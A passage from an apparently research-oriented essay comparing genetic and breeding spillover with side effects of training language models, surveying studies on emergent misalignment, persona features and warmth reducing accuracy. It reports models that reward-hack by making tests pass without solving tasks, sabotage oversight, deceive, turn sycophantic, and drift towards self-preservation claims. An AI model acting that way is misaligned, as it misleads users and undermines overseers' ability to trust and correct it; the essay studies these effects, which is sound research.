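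Miller's remaining argument is that animals track predators, mates and kin so reliably that development can't limit evolution much. Turner answers that animals might do this equally well whether genes specify the concepts or only cues and rewards. That seems right, so neither good adaptation nor heritability can show which of the two genes specify. Heritability therefore also lends shard theory little support. Pope expected genes to explain about half the variance in a typical trait, but thought shard theory ruled out only extreme genetic determinism.

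### Picking out a concept by example

Turner assumes that a circuit can find a concept only if it has the concept's location. One critic of the essay suggested that the circuit could search by example instead. If genes encoded the equivalent of ten pictures of trees, a mature brain could find the neuron that responded most strongly to them and connect a reaction to it. The critic uses pictures only as an illustration and argues that a few compressed cues might be enough.

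Death might have cues of this kind, because it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves the dead unable to act. The cues wouldn't have to match the concept perfectly. People who believe in ghosts still know that a dead lion can't attack them, so the same cues would pick out a usable concept in their brains too.

Defenders of Turner's argument object that some of these cues, such as illness, are learned concepts with no fixed location in the brain. They add that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If genes attached fear to the concept, children should become afraid soon after they grasp it. The critic accepts that fear of death could come from other fears, and expects genes to pick out only a few concepts in this way.

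Imprinting in birds is a real example of something similar. A newly hatched duckling follows a large moving object nearby, learns to recognise it and stays attached to it. The innate cue is crude, but at that age the object is nearly always the mother. Another commenter suggested that human genes could attach reward to the face a child sees most often. That would also work for adoptive parents, but it would single out particular people by their appearance. Turner doubts that it would locate the general concept of a family.

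Cues can also come from inside the body. Organisms regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had complex brains, so genes could reuse those older systems as signals for learning, in addition to sight and sound. Turner largely agreed, but didn't see how this would make love for family easier to specify.

Byrnes's predictors already do much of what the critic proposed. In both schemes, a few innate cues mark examples, and the neurons that respond to those examples are then found, by learning in Byrnes's scheme and by a search in the critic's. But the search selects one concept, while a predictor learns to react to everything that helps it predict the innate signal. If genes could select single concepts, they could change one value with little effect on others.

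### What each account predicts about genetic correlations

Under shard theory, a variant that strengthens an innate reward should move every value that people learn from it. The size of each change depends on how much the value draws on that reward. Suppose that affiliation draws on warmth (with a weight of 0.8) and excitement (0.6), dominance on other people's deference (0.8) and excitement (0.6), and risk-taking on excitement alone (1.0). If the strengths of the three rewards vary genetically by the same amount and independently of one another, the genetic correlations are:

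- Affiliation and dominance: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- Affiliation and risk-taking: 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60
- Dominance and risk-taking: 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60

The weights are invented, but they show how selection could still raise affiliation alone. It would have to act on variants that affect warmth, because any variant that affects excitement changes all three.

In Byrnes's account, the drives to feel liked and to feel feared come from different circuits, but arousal multiplies both. Suppose each drive's strength is its circuit's sensitivity times arousal. If genes cause equal and independent percentage variation in arousal and in each sensitivity, the genetic correlation between the drives (on a percentage scale) is 0.5. If the genetic variance in arousal is only a quarter of that in each sensitivity, the correlation falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Compassion and the wish to be liked should have a higher genetic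 correlation because they also share a circuit, unless genetic differences in what triggers that circuit lower the correlation.

Miller expects many specialised adaptations where shard theory has a few crude rewards, and suggests that personality traits may organise the genetic influences on values. Adaptations could still share genes, because most genes have several functions. The positions therefore imply these patterns:

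| Position | Expected genetic correlations |
|---|---|
| Shard theory | High between values learned from the same rewards, with few independent dimensions overall |
| Byrnes's circuits | Compassion close to the wish to be liked, the wish to be feared further away, and arousal linking all three |
| Miller's adaptations | Clusters that follow evolved functions and personality traits, with more independent dimensions |
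| Concepts picked out by example | Some variants that affect a single learned value |

Existing twin data could help to count the dimensions of genetic influence on personality. Henry and colleagues found that answers to single personality questions were still heritable after controlling for 25 personality facets. This seems hard to reconcile with a theory that posits only a few rewards, but genes can also alter learning rates and senses, which would add dimensions. If genetic correlations in the variation left after controlling for the facets formed clusters, that would favour shard theory over many specialised influences.

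Byrnes also tentatively predicts that thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, want status more than their compassion would suggest. Researchers could test part of this with existing genome-wide studies of risk-taking and agreeableness, but they would also need a large study of the wish for status that distinguishes wanting to be liked from wanting to be feared. Studies of sociability can't make this distinction because, as *Heritability* notes, some people seek company to be loved and others to be feared.

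If people learn their values from innate rewards, genetic correlations between values should also depend on what their surroundings give them to learn. The same reward might draw people to politics in one country and to sport in another. Comparing genetic correlations across countries would test this, if the questionnaires measured the same thing in each. Changes in the correlations with age are harder to interpret, because innate circuits mature while people are learning.

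Like heritability, genetic correlations can't show where a nearly universal value, such as the wish to stay alive, comes from. They also can't distinguish one reward that shapes two learned values from one gene that acts in two separate hard-coded circuits, since both would make the values rise and fall together. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the strength of a reward in an animal and check whether the values it had learned from that reward changed too.

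The third limit is that genome-wide studies mostly detect average effects. If finding company more rewarding made 60% of people keener to lead and 40% less keen by the same amount, depending on their experience, the average effect would be a fifth of the effect on each person. Effects that depend on combinations of genes are even harder to detect. Byrnes imagines 1,000 variants that affect thrill-seeking and another 1,000 that affect how easily bones break. If sports injuries depend on the product of the two traits, a million pairs of variants interact, each with an effect far too small to find. Social values that depend on combinations of rewards could likewise have genetic links that these studies miss.

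## Decide what carries over from genomes to training signals

The pessimistic lesson that some people draw from genetics for AI depends on an argument like this:

1. Genes shape values through a coarse signal, such as the strength of an innate reward.
2. When that signal changes, several social motivations change together.
3. They change together because the signal is coarse.
4. Rewards and preference labels are coarse in the same way.
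5. Therefore, training with them will also change several values together.

Premise 1 is plausible, although researchers disagree about how many innate circuits there are. Premise 2 is only partly true, because selection that combines thousands of variants can be fairly precise when the traits have a low genetic correlation, as the Big Five personality traits do on average. So genetics gives us, at most, a reason to expect spillover between similar traits.

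An optimistic argument starts from the same first premise. Nearly everyone comes to care about friends and family, although genes probably can't specify those concepts, so a coarse signal must be enough to instil a value reliably. This argument relies on the genes that everyone shares, while the pessimistic one relies on the genes that differ between people.

### Shared genes and genes that vary

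Twin and genome-wide studies can't show how precisely the genes everyone shares build a motivation, because those genes don't vary. Suppose 500 genes, identical in everyone, build a circuit that rewards company and affect nothing else. Suppose also that variants in other genes alter general arousal, which affects both affiliation and risk-taking. A genome-wide study would find a high genetic correlation between affiliation and risk-taking, even though the 500 genes affect only the circuit that rewards company. The opposite error is also possible. If one circuit produced both the wish for company and the wish for rank, but the only variants in the population altered people's sensitivity to friendly voices, the genetic correlation between the two wishes could be close to zero.

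Past selection also makes the surviving variants unrepresentative, because variants with large harmful side effects tend to disappear and very useful ones spread until everybody has them.

Comparisons between species are more informative, because genes that don't vary within one species can differ between two. In the cross between deer mice and oldfield mice, for example, some regions of the genome seemed to affect only nest building. Evolution can therefore produce fairly narrow changes, at least in simple behaviours.

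Genetic correlations describe the effects of a slight change in a signal when the rest of the system stays the same, so they are better evidence about the side effects of adjusting a reward than about whether training can build a value.

### Selecting animals and adjusting weights

An animal that reproduces passes on a random half of its variants, whether they helped it or not. Selection separates the useful ones from the rest only over many animals and generations. Gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, works differently. It summarises the model's errors on a batch of examples as one number, the loss *L*. It then calculates how *L* would change if each weight *w* were slightly larger, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss:

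change in *w* = −*η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. In a model with a billion weights, a random step of the same length would typically change the loss by only about 1/30,000 as much, and half the time it would increase the loss.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that this difference undermines the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can influence motives only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. They compare natural selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. That network's quirks are hard to predict from the outer algorithm's objective, but this gives little reason to expect the same difficulty with a network that developers train directly on data they know.

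*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. The essay is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues against building superhuman AI. The essay argues that our ancestors benefited from looking honest and friendly, but a small genome had no room for complete rules for when lying is safe, so genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it can make a model look honest without making it care about honesty.

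That account of human honesty is speculative, and according to the supplement, biologists haven't settled how these traits evolved. But being able to adjust every weight still doesn't give control over every value, because the model may use the same weights for something else.

The resulting spillover follows an equation very similar to the one that breeders use. Treat any behaviour that researchers can score as a trait, such as how readily a model admits mistakes. Let *J* be a table that records how much each trait would change if each weight rose slightly. If the loss depends only on these traits, one small step of gradient descent gives:

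change in traits = *η* × *J**J*ᵀ × training gradient

The training gradient has one number per trait, which measures how strongly the loss favours that trait. The matrix *J**J*ᵀ takes the place of the G matrix in the breeder's equation. If admitting mistakes and flattering the user depend on the same weights, training on one will also change the other.

So the mathematics of spillover carries over, at least for small steps, but the numbers don't, because the G matrix depends on which variants a population contains, while *J**J*ᵀ depends on how the model uses its weights. A network with a billion weights has enough room for two traits to have almost no overlap, so if they do overlap, a shortage of weights isn't the reason.

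### Concepts that exist before fine-tuning

Turner argues that genes can't attach a reward directly to an abstract concept, because they set up the brain before it has learned any. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that such a model needs an early understanding of concepts like honesty and helpfulness, and argues that this makes these concepts more likely to shape its motivations. Developers don't need to know where the model represents a concept, because gradient descent can strengthen whichever connections make the model act on it.

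Understanding a concept doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it, though. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a system that learns to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk. Similarly, a model can describe how a loyal friend would behave without being loyal. This is a good reason not to treat a model's knowledge of ethics as evidence of its values, but further training might still connect the two.

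A model's existing concepts may also affect which traits spillover reaches. When genes vary, traits that depend on the same circuits should change together. In a language model, traits that people associate in writing may change together, which could help explain emergent misalignment.

### The information budget

We can also compare the two signals by how much information each provides. One bit rules out half of the possibilities. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, considers two parents with 16 offspring, of which two survive. Selection keeps one in eight, so it supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For mammals, Yudkowsky puts the figure at roughly 1 bit per generation, which all the variants under selection must share. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, restates a 1995 result that sets an even lower limit for any one part of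 an organism, typically a small fraction of a bit.

Other results allow much faster rates. In a postscript, Worden responds to the physicist David MacKay, who found that recombination lets a population gain information at a rate that grows with the square root of the genome's size. For a genome of three billion letters, that square root is about 55,000.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) helps to explain the disagreement. It proved that a population can't gain more than *k* × *N* × *C* bits per generation, where *N* is the population size, *k* is the number of selected parents per offspring and *C* measures how much fitness varies. If exactly one animal in eight reproduces, *C* is 3 bits, so a population of 1,000 animals with two selected parents each can gain at most 6,000 bits per generation.

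Strong selection falls far short of this ceiling. In the extreme case it gains only one bit per unit of *C*, which here gives the original figure of 3. Weak selection on many variants is much more efficient. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 1,000 loci each held only about 0.09 bits but together specified the trait with 88 bits.

Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* uses a thought experiment to connect information with precision. An imprisoned geneticist breeds flies to send a message to a colleague outside, who catches one fly and reads its genome. The more distinct varieties the prisoner can reliably produce, the longer the message can be and the more precisely selection can specify a fly. With a mutation rate of one in 1,000 per letter, a population of identical short genomes could hold about 690 bits. Long genomes that recombine could hold about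 115,000 bits, with selection only slightly favouring one version of each letter.

The capacity in this model grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky argued that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but a simulation did not confirm this limit, and a second version of the simulation showed the same inverse-square pattern that Watkins derived. The 3-bit calculation is therefore useful for estimating what one strong act of selection can convey, but it is a poor guide to what evolution can achieve overall.

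A preference label supplies at most 1 bit of information, and less if the choice is predictable or the rater makes mistakes. If raters choose wrongly 20% of the time, each label supplies at most about 0.28 bits.

That is still plenty for choosing among concepts a model already has. Picking out one of a million takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits. Twenty perfect labels would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining concepts, and if 20% of the labels were wrong, the theoretical minimum would be about 72. A value that combined ten concepts would take about 200 bits, plus more to specify how much each one matters. Since developers can collect many thousands of labels, the number of bits need not limit how precisely they can instil a value.

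### When the examples fit more than one value

Labels can distinguish between possible values only if those values predict different choices. Suppose a developer wants a model to be honest, and in all 10,000 comparisons the honest answer is also the one that pleases the user. The labels contain far more than 20 bits, but they don't separate honesty from the wish to please.

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and each predicts the raters' choices correctly 90% of the time. Because they make the same prediction in every comparison, the odds are still 1 to 1 after all 10,000 labels. Now suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw, and one answer points out the flaw while the other praises the plan. If the rater prefers the honest answer, the odds in favour of honesty rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so three such labels raise them to 729 to 1.

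But raters may prefer the praise. If they choose it in 18 out of 30 such comparisons, the odds become about 530,000 to 1 in favour of pleasing the user, so the labels very clearly specify the wrong value.

A network can also learn more than one explanation of the same labels. A simple model might score answers by adding up two features, one for honesty and one for pleasing the user. If the two always occur together, the labels determine only their combined contribution. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent strengthens both. If the feature for pleasing is twice as active, its weight also grows twice as fast, so it supplies 80% of the score. Large networks are more complicated, but they also tend to learn some patterns more easily than others. When the examples fit several values equally well, this tendency influences which ones the network learns.

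Some pairs of values are even harder to separate. Honesty and the wish to *seem* honest, for example, lead to different answers only when the model could get away with a falsehood. A rater who can't detect the falsehood will favour the more convincing answer, whether or not it's true. More labels from the same rater won't help, so the developer needs a rater who knows the truth, or questions whose answers someone can check.

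Breeders face the same problem. The fox score, for example, combined fearlessness and affiliation. A breeder could add a test that separates the two, but would still have to choose among existing variants or wait for new mutations. A developer can write new examples that separate honesty from flattery and train on them the same day.

### Natural selection, dog breeding or learning in one lifetime

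Much of the debate about AI and evolution is about which process training most resembles. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is natural selection, which favoured people who had more surviving children but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. They think training will likewise produce AI systems that want something other than what their developers rewarded.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes this description. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and one trait selection favoured was the desire for sex, which people still have. If the analogy holds, AI systems should be more likely to do what training selected them for. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* adds that evolution succeeded as measured by reproductive success, which human intelligence enormously increased.

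Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, objects that evolution works on two levels, genetic selection and learning within a lifetime, and AI training doesn't. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Selection then changes the species' genes slightly, and death erases what each brain learned, except what culture passes on. Modern people learned their values in the modern world, rather than learning them in the ancestral environment and then moving to a new one. Our use of contraception is therefore weak evidence about how a trained model will behave in a new situation.

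Pope, like Barnett and colleagues, thinks that learning within a lifetime is a better comparison, because it adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. For example, Barnett and colleagues say that a person raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree. Twin studies often find that the shared family environment has little influence, but this doesn't contradict the example, because a norm that everyone learns adds nothing to the differences between people. A weakness of the example is that children also have innate rewards that their parents didn't choose, while developers choose the rewards themselves.

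Buckman disagrees in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, pointing out that people learn continuously, while deep learning usually separates training from use, and that pretraining uses text from the entire internet. These differences matter more for how quickly a model can adapt than for whether training on one trait changes another.

Selective breeding is the closest of the three for that question. Breeders and developers both choose what to reward, start from something that already has many traits, and judge the results with a limited set of measurements. Dogs are an encouraging example because most breeds rarely attack people. But selecting on a measured trait can damage unmeasured ones. Breeders who selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Raters who reward confident answers might make a model worse at admitting uncertainty,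 and nobody would notice unless they tested for it.

Dog breeding is an imperfect analogy for training a model. Gradient descent can change a model far more efficiently than breeding can change a dog. But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how they vary, while a new model may change in ways that nobody has thought to measure.

### What would confirm or refute the lesson

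Barnett and colleagues complain that arguments from evolution to AI rarely make predictions that researchers can test on existing models. The genetic lesson does make some:

| Test | If the lesson holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add examples that separate the target from similar values | Side effects remain large | Side effects fall towards zero |
| Repeat the training with different examples and random starting points | The same traits shift in the same direction | The shifts vary at random |
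| Replace yes-or-no labels with detailed feedback | Side effects shrink | Side effects stay the same |
| Hold other traits constant during training | The target changes less, as the measured correlations predict | The target changes as much as before |

The comparison with detailed feedback tests premise 3. If a model trained on detailed explanations shows as much spillover as one trained on simple labels, the spillover isn't caused by the coarseness of the signal and probably comes from how the model represents the traits.

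As in breeding experiments, each test needs several trained models and several controls. The controls should receive the same amount of training, but on neutral examples. Researchers should also test the models in situations unlike the training examples, where hidden side effects could appear.

The strongest evidence against the lesson would be a group of models that became reliably more honest in new situations after training on preference labels alone, while no other trait changed by more than, say, 5% as much. Researchers would have to choose the other traits and the threshold in advance. Otherwise, supporters of the lesson could always claim that an unmeasured trait had changed, and critics could dismiss any side effect as too small to matter.

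## Measure what else changes when a model is trained for one trait

A breeder has to compare groups of animals that already differ from one another. A developer can copy a model exactly, so every comparison starts from the same individual. To measure spillover, researchers:

1. Choose a set of traits and write test questions for each one.
2. Score the original model on every trait.
3. Make one copy of the model per trait and train it to show more of that trait.
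4. Score every copy on every trait and subtract the original model's scores.
5. Put the differences in a table, with a row for each trained trait and a column for each measured trait.

The diagonal shows how much each copy of the model changed on the trait it was trained for, and the other cells show spillover onto other traits. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives the spillover per unit of change in the target trait, the same ratio used to measure precision in genes and breeding.

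Like a genetic correlation matrix, the spillover table shows which traits change together. But a genetic correlation matrix is symmetric by definition, while training for X may change Y much more than training for Y changes X. Spillover also depends on the examples, the method and the amount of training, whereas genetic correlations depend on the variants in a population. Finally, a side effect of training can be larger than the intended effect, but a genetic correlation can't exceed 1.

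### Twenty-four traits in three models

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, filled in such a table for 24 traits, including power-seeking, risk-taking and agreeableness. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before its developers trained it to act as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised each trait in up to four ways: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reward training. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 rescored 1,200 of them, and its scores correlated at 0.92 with the originals.

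In the median run, the other traits moved on average 0.27 times as far as the target trait. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model. Fine-tuning on fifty written examples was about as imprecise as reward training, even though the examples contain far more detail than a numerical reward. This is some evidence against the claim that spillover comes from the coarseness of the signal.

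These are some side effects of fine-tuning, averaged over the models. One unit is the standard deviation of a trait's scores across answers from the original model and its trained copies, after an adjustment that stretches the ends of the scale.

| Trained trait | Trait that also changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
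| Cooperation | Agreeableness | −0.52 |
| Risk-taking | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Honesty and humility | Narcissism | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty and humility | −0.08 |

The last two rows show how asymmetric the effects can be. Across all pairs of traits, how much fine-tuning for X changed Y barely predicted how much fine-tuning for Y changed X (rank correlation 0.18). The effects of reward training were much more symmetric (0.56). One possible reason is that a reward for a single trait changes the model only in ways that affect that trait's score, while fine-tuning makes it imitate everything in the examples, including their tone and confidence. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never expressed just one trait, so some of the spillover may come from the text and not from the model.

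They also tested whether data on human personality predict the side effects in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 converted published correlations between human traits into predicted side effects, which had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the observed effects of fine-tuning. Results from the other two models predicted the observed effects much better, at 0.71. The human data were ordinary correlations, so this doesn't test whether genetic correlations would predict better. The human-based prediction clearly failed for cooperation, since training for it made the models less agreeable, the opposite of what human psychology suggests.

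A factor analysis, which looks for groups of traits that rise and fall together, found three groups that accounted for about half of the variance. Power-seeking, risk-taking, narcissism and sycophancy were in one group, while agreeableness and care for the user were in another. In these models, something like dominance tends to rise with risk-taking, while the closest measure of affiliation moves more independently. But fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness in two of the three models, so the table can't show how raising it would have affected other traits in those two.

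Some of the spillover had little to do with the target trait. Whichever trait Hunter and colleagues trained for, Qwen3.5-9B tended to refuse fewer harmful requests, show less care for the user and claim sentience more often. They call this drift, although unlike genetic drift it has a consistent direction. Across the 24 traits, the average shift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version. Training on neutral examples moved traits about half as much as typical spillover, so neutral controls are important here.

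Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. The agreement between models suggests that most of the pattern isn't chance, but the result for any one combination could be.

### When good traits spread

Spillover can also be desirable. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, made a similar table for 15 values in eight models. They searched existing preference data for pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value, and trained a copy of each model to prefer that answer. Related values rose together. Training for justice also produced more talk of fairness, and training for empathy produced more understanding.

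The trained models then received 500 harmful instructions from a test called AdvBench, and GPT-o4-mini judged their responses. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made models refuse more often, although the training examples didn't come only from safety datasets. Training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence or deception did. Training for any of the 15 values made the models more validating and more inclined to express empathy.

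However, these tests combined training with an instruction to express the value, and in models that already worked as assistants, the instruction caused most of the increase. In Mistral's assistant model, the target value appeared in 2.8% of answers before training, 4.5% after training, 42.9% with the instruction alone and 48.8% with both. The results show that a model expressing one good value can also express others more, but they are weaker evidence about what the training itself changed.

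How researchers intervene also affects which values change together. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared methods that push a model's internal activity towards one of Schwartz's human values. Some methods shifted the other values as Schwartz's theory predicts, while others changed the target value about as accurately but shifted related values unpredictably.

### Warmth and accuracy

Warmth is close to affiliation, and developers deliberately train models for it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-70B, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. GPT-4o scored the models' test answers,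 and the researchers checked its scores against human ones.

The warm models made more errors on all four tests, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap also widened when users said they were sad.

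The controls give convincing evidence that warmth caused the drop in accuracy. Two models trained on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style, did about as well as they had before training, or better. The warm models mostly scored as well as before in mathematics and general knowledge, and they refused plainly harmful requests about as often. Their shorter answers explained little of the difference. The later journal article, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, has a more cautious title but reports the same trade-off.

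In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training weakened safety when users tried to trick the model into giving harmful answers. This needn't contradict the earlier result, because a model can become easier to manipulate while still refusing blunt requests. They also asked whether empathy itself causes the damage or whether the cause is how researchers build the training data. If the warm examples include few hostile users, for instance, the model has little chance to learn to be both warm and firm.

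### From insecure code to harmful advice

In the best-known case of spillover, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

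*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. GPT-4o judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and was still reasonably coherent.

Two controls suggested that the insecure code alone wasn't responsible. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Betley and colleagues proposed that intention made the difference, because a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher but wouldn't slip flaws into a customer's program.

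Later work found limits to the teaching control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and again found almost no misalignment on the eight standard questions. When they added a note that the answer was for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%, though in GPT-4o it was only 0.3%. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and found no protective effect. Models trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for ordinary insecure code. The teaching frame therefore largely removes the effect in OpenAI's models on ordinary questions, but this finding doesn't hold generally.

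### Broad misalignment in newer models

A single misalignment rate also does not show which behaviours changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and scored them on eight behaviours, using Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control copies on good answers to the same prompts, and these copies barely changed.

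The scores below show how much worse each model became, as a fraction of how much worse it could have become. For example, a model that deceives in 60% of cases before training and 80% after scores 0.5, because its rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
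| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B seems almost unaffected when judged by the overall score, but its deception rose a lot. Many pairs of fine-tuned models had identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, but in 68% of those pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The eight models trained on insecure code, the original dataset, had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but the training increased discrimination by 0.18.

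The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Newer training methods may have made models more robust, but the result for Qwen3.8-27B may instead reflect how it was fine-tuned. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the added weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

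Spillover seems hard to avoid once a model learns bad examples well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models that fitted their training examples better usually gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would teach the advice with less spillover, but none did to any meaningful extent.

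They also found that the original model partly determines where misalignment appears. Its internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards. The amount of misalignment also depended on the data. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers from a chemistry forum caused more than fine-tuning on the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some.

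Misalignment can also depend on the subject of the question. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training that makes a model more harmful can also make it less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

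### Learning to cheat

In all of these misalignment experiments, researchers chose the bad examples. But reward training can produce bad behaviour that nobody chose, because a model may find a way to get a high score without doing the task, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking.

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in this way in the company's own training environments became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues write that the model was still misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

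An earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), found narrower effects when it trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they deceived more, made up more facts and more often sabotaged attempts to oversee them. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because a model could become much more deceptive without failing OpenAI's main test, which counted only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

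Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers and gave only a score. Rewarding wrong answers in several subjects, including health and car maintenance, made the model broadly misaligned. A single score per answer holds too little information to describe a malicious character in any detail, which suggests that the model could already represent one and that the reward only had to select it.

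### A shared character as the cause

Wang and colleagues propose that this is how emergent misalignment works. A model learns to imitate many characters, including fictional villains, from the text it is trained on. If developers then train it on bad car advice, it could learn the narrow rule of giving bad advice about cars, or it could become more like a character who gives bad advice about everything. Either change would make the training examples more probable. If the character is already well developed, a small change to the weights may be enough to strengthen it, while the narrow rule also requires the model to distinguish cars from other topics. The character would correspond to a shared pathway in genetics, because strengthening it would affect the model's advice on many topics.

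Gradient descent would then mostly strengthen the character, just as it favours the more active of two features that fit the same labels. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites research in which the broad solution had a lower loss and was more stable than the narrow one.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked out the features that had become more active. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", was strongly active on speech by morally dubious characters. It is an example of a persona direction, a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with a character trait across many topics.

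Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. A GPT-4o grader scored the answers to 44 questions. The direction also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. After training on bad answers, o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

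The approach works outside OpenAI too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

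In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models on character directly. GPT-5 wrote answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and cars in the voice of an evil assistant. GPT-4.1-mini judged Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to be far more misaligned after training on these answers than after training on merely incorrect advice. Training on the evil answers hardly changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered them.

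These results show that a character can spread from one subject to others. They are weaker evidence that bad advice causes misalignment by teaching a character, because the incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in these two models. The evil answers were also openly malicious, so their broad effect is less surprising. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from inside the models as correlational.

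### Forgetting, lost ability and overlapping features

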